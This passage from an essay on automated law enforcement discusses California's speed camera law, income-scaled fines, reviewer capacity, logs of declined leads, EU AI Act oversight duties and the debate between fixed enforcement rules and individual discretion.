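| 16–25 mph over | $100 | $50 | $20 |
| 26 mph or more over | $200 | $100 | $40 |
| 100 mph or more | $500 | $250 | $100 |

Scaling fines changes the cost of a ticket but not who gets one. In the earlier example, drivers in neighbourhood A received 20 tickets a month and drivers in neighbourhood B received 40, at $100 each. If everyone in B paid half the fine and nobody paid late, each neighbourhood would owe $2,000 a month, but drivers in B would still receive twice as many tickets.

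The scale stops at the income limit, so a nurse and a millionaire can pay the same fine. Making fines proportional to income at every level would require cities to check everyone's earnings.

Indigent people can also do community service or pay in instalments of no more than $25 a month. Blodgett notes that cities can only respond to an unpaid fine by sending more notices. That spares poor drivers the mounting late fees and licence suspensions seen in Chicago, but it also lets rich drivers ignore the fine.

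California's results so far concern speed, so they don't yet show whether its rules reduce racial disparity. *Vehicle Code section 22430* requires each city to publish a racial and economic equity analysis by March of its programme's fifth year, including the number of notices by ZIP code and the number sent to low-income people. The law doesn't require a count by the driver's race, so these analyses may have the same weakness as Chicago's, which had to infer race from addresses.

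### Limiting leads to what staff can review

An agency can avoid choosing among leads by producing only as many as it can review. The hypothetical agency could search a random one in 18 accounts and get about 500 flags instead of 9,000. Each group's offenders would face the same risk as in a lottery without severity bands, and 17 out of 18 people would not have their accounts searched. But the agency would find only about 11 of the 200 serious cases, which may be acceptable for minor fraud but hardly for child abuse.

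California limits the number of cameras by population, with 33 for San Francisco and 18 camera locations in Oakland. This restrains surveillance, but it doesn't match the number of flags to the number of reviewers. Between mid-May and mid-June 2026, Oakland's contractor, Verra Mobility, fell behind because there were more violations than it had expected and several trainee reviewers dropped out. The law sets deadlines for processing violations, so the city issued far fewer notices. Some drivers escaped a fine because of a staff shortage rather than a decision that their cases mattered less.

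The law also bars cities from paying contractors per ticket. San Francisco pays $3,750 per camera per month, so its contractor has no reason to inflate the number of violations. But a flat fee gives a contractor less reason to hire reviewers. Cities could require a minimum review capacity and, when flags exceed it, a random draw to choose which ones are reviewed.

Tip lines can't easily limit the reports they take, because the next one may concern a child in danger. Police control how many decoys they run and how many searches they start themselves, so they could cut back on both when the queue gets too long.

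### Records of declined leads

Measuring disparity at every stage requires a record of the leads that staff turned down. In the table above, the agency could tell from outcomes alone that B's offenders faced 1.8 times the risk of A's. With the record, it could also see that staff put 5.6 per cent of B's flags in the serious band, compared with 1.4 per cent of A's, and then drew from both groups' remaining flags at the same rate. It would then know to examine its definition of serious cases rather than the lottery.

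California's privacy rules make such a log difficult to keep. Cities must destroy a photograph within five business days if it doesn't lead to a notice. They must report how many notices officials dismiss at each level of review, but those reviews begin only after a notice is sent. If the people screening photographs gave some drivers the benefit of the doubt more often than others, the photographs that could show it would be destroyed within about a week.

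A city could still keep an anonymous record of the time, the site, the measured speed and the reason for rejecting the flag. To compare groups, it would have to add the owner's neighbourhood to the record before deleting the plate number.

### What EU law requires

Under *Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act, authorities that use software classed as high-risk must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. They must also keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

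The rules are stricter for software that identifies people from recorded footage. To search for a particular suspect, police generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need it when they first identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They must document each use and may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on a match.

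These duties are weaker than a full record of declined leads. A log may show that the software flagged someone without showing why an officer closed the case. Six months is also short, since a defendant may not learn of the flag until much later.

Many detectors, such as cameras that only measure speed, may fall outside the high-risk rules. Statewatch's *Annex I* lists high-risk law-enforcement uses such as judging the reliability of evidence and assessing the risk that a person will offend. European Commission guidance classifies software that predicts whether a specific person will commit a crime as high-risk.

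The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier moved the date to December 2, 2027 for law enforcement and other listed uses. The Council of the EU (2026) says the date was moved because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by the new date are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A police force that already has such software may therefore have until 2030 to comply.

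The amendments also let authorities process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they don't require the authorities using the software to do so.

### Fixed rules or individual judgement?

Murray calls it a myth that prosecutors decide each case on its facts, as critics of fixed rules say officials should, and points out that prosecutors have at various times left alone categories of crime including lynching, domestic violence and offences by police officers. Murray mainly contrasts reform prosecutors, who tend to publish such policies, with conventional ones, who have often kept them informal and hidden, in ways that tended to preserve inequalities of race, class and gender. Keeping a policy hidden also prevents victims from challenging it.

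Defenders of individual judgement argue that prosecutors must faithfully execute the laws that legislators pass, so they may decline particular cases but not cancel a law by policy. Parsh and Hessick set out this constitutional argument in *The Nuances of Prosecutorial Nonenforcement*. A more practical argument is that individual judgement allows for mercy and context, because a rule written in advance won't foresee cases like a driver rushing an injured child to hospital.

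Losing room for mercy is a real drawback, but officials don't show mercy evenly. In Florida, officers were more lenient with white drivers. Parsh and Hessick describe methods between a rigid rule and a free choice, including presumptions against enforcement. An office could decline a certain kind of case by default, let staff make exceptions if they give written reasons, and check whether they make exceptions more often against one group.

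Under California's camera law, a vehicle's owner can raise excuses only after getting a ticket. The owner can ask for a review, then a hearing, and then appeal to a court for $25. This process can excuse a driver with an injured child, for example, but it favours people who have the time and confidence to contest a ticket.

A written policy also depends on the people who carry it out. Murray reports that some prosecutors have undermined their bosses' policies in charging papers and in court, and that police have kept making arrests they knew would not lead to prosecution. A consistent rule can still be unfair, as the supervisor's police-record rule was. Parsh and Hessick are right that debating rules in the abstract can't replace examining what a particular rule does.

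### Should agencies pursue everyone?

Full enforcement removes case selection. If detection is equal and accurate, everyone who commits the same offence faces the same consequence. Many criminologists think a high chance of being caught deters people more than a heavy penalty does, so legislators could lower the penalty. If the chance of a fine rises from 5 to 90 per cent, cutting the fine from $900 to $50 keeps the average fine per offence at $45.

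California did something like this with speed cameras. Its fines start at $50 and put no points on the driver's record. At San Francisco's camera sites, the share of vehicles going at least 10 miles an hour over the limit fell from 11 to 2 per cent in a year, according to SFMTA's *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79% at Speed Safety Camera* (2026). Oakland's counts showed an average fall of 70 per cent.

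These results fit the theory but can't separate the effect of the chance of being caught from that of signs and publicity. Drivers may also speed up again after passing the camera. Blodgett describes a study near Philadelphia in which roads without cameras had 1.5 to 2 times the crash rate of a road with them.

Even near-certain fines don't stop everyone. Blodgett reports that a minority of drivers in New York City get more than 20 camera tickets a year, and that these drivers are five times as likely as average to be in a crash that kills or severely injures someone. Other drivers avoid detection, so a system meant to fine every violation falls on people who keep their plates readable. In 2023, fake, missing or covered number plates accounted for about 65 per cent of the citations that the city's system rejected, up from 25 per cent in 2014.

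The strongest objection to full enforcement is that it punishes so many people. Oakland issued 193,508 camera citations in four months. Legislators who wrote older laws could assume that police would catch few offenders, and they often set penalties to match. As detection improves, they can lower a fine in proportion, which they can't do with a criminal record. Full enforcement is therefore much easier to defend for an offense with a $50 civil penalty than for possession of a small amount of a drug.

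Some supporters of strict enforcement reply that it gets bad laws repealed, because voters and legislators feel their effects. Lack of enforcement can keep a bad law on the books, like the adultery bans that prosecutors were ignoring in 1930.

Enforcing a law doesn't necessarily lead to its repeal. In July 2026 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors adopted its *Resolution affirming San Francisco's support for the Speed Safety System Pilot Program*, which urged the city to explore adding more cameras. This is only a weak test, since most people presumably want some speed limit. If there is a backlash, politicians may remove the detector and keep the law. A September 2025 headline on Streetsblog San Francisco's *speed cameras* page is about Republicans targeting the traffic cameras in Washington, DC.

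Enforcement can also go on for a long time without pressure for repeal if it falls mainly on people with little political influence. Chicago kept its cameras despite the heavy penalties in Black neighbourhoods.

An expiry date would at least force legislators to decide whether to continue a programme. California's camera programme ends on January 1, 2032 unless they extend it, and San Francisco's equity analysis is due before then.
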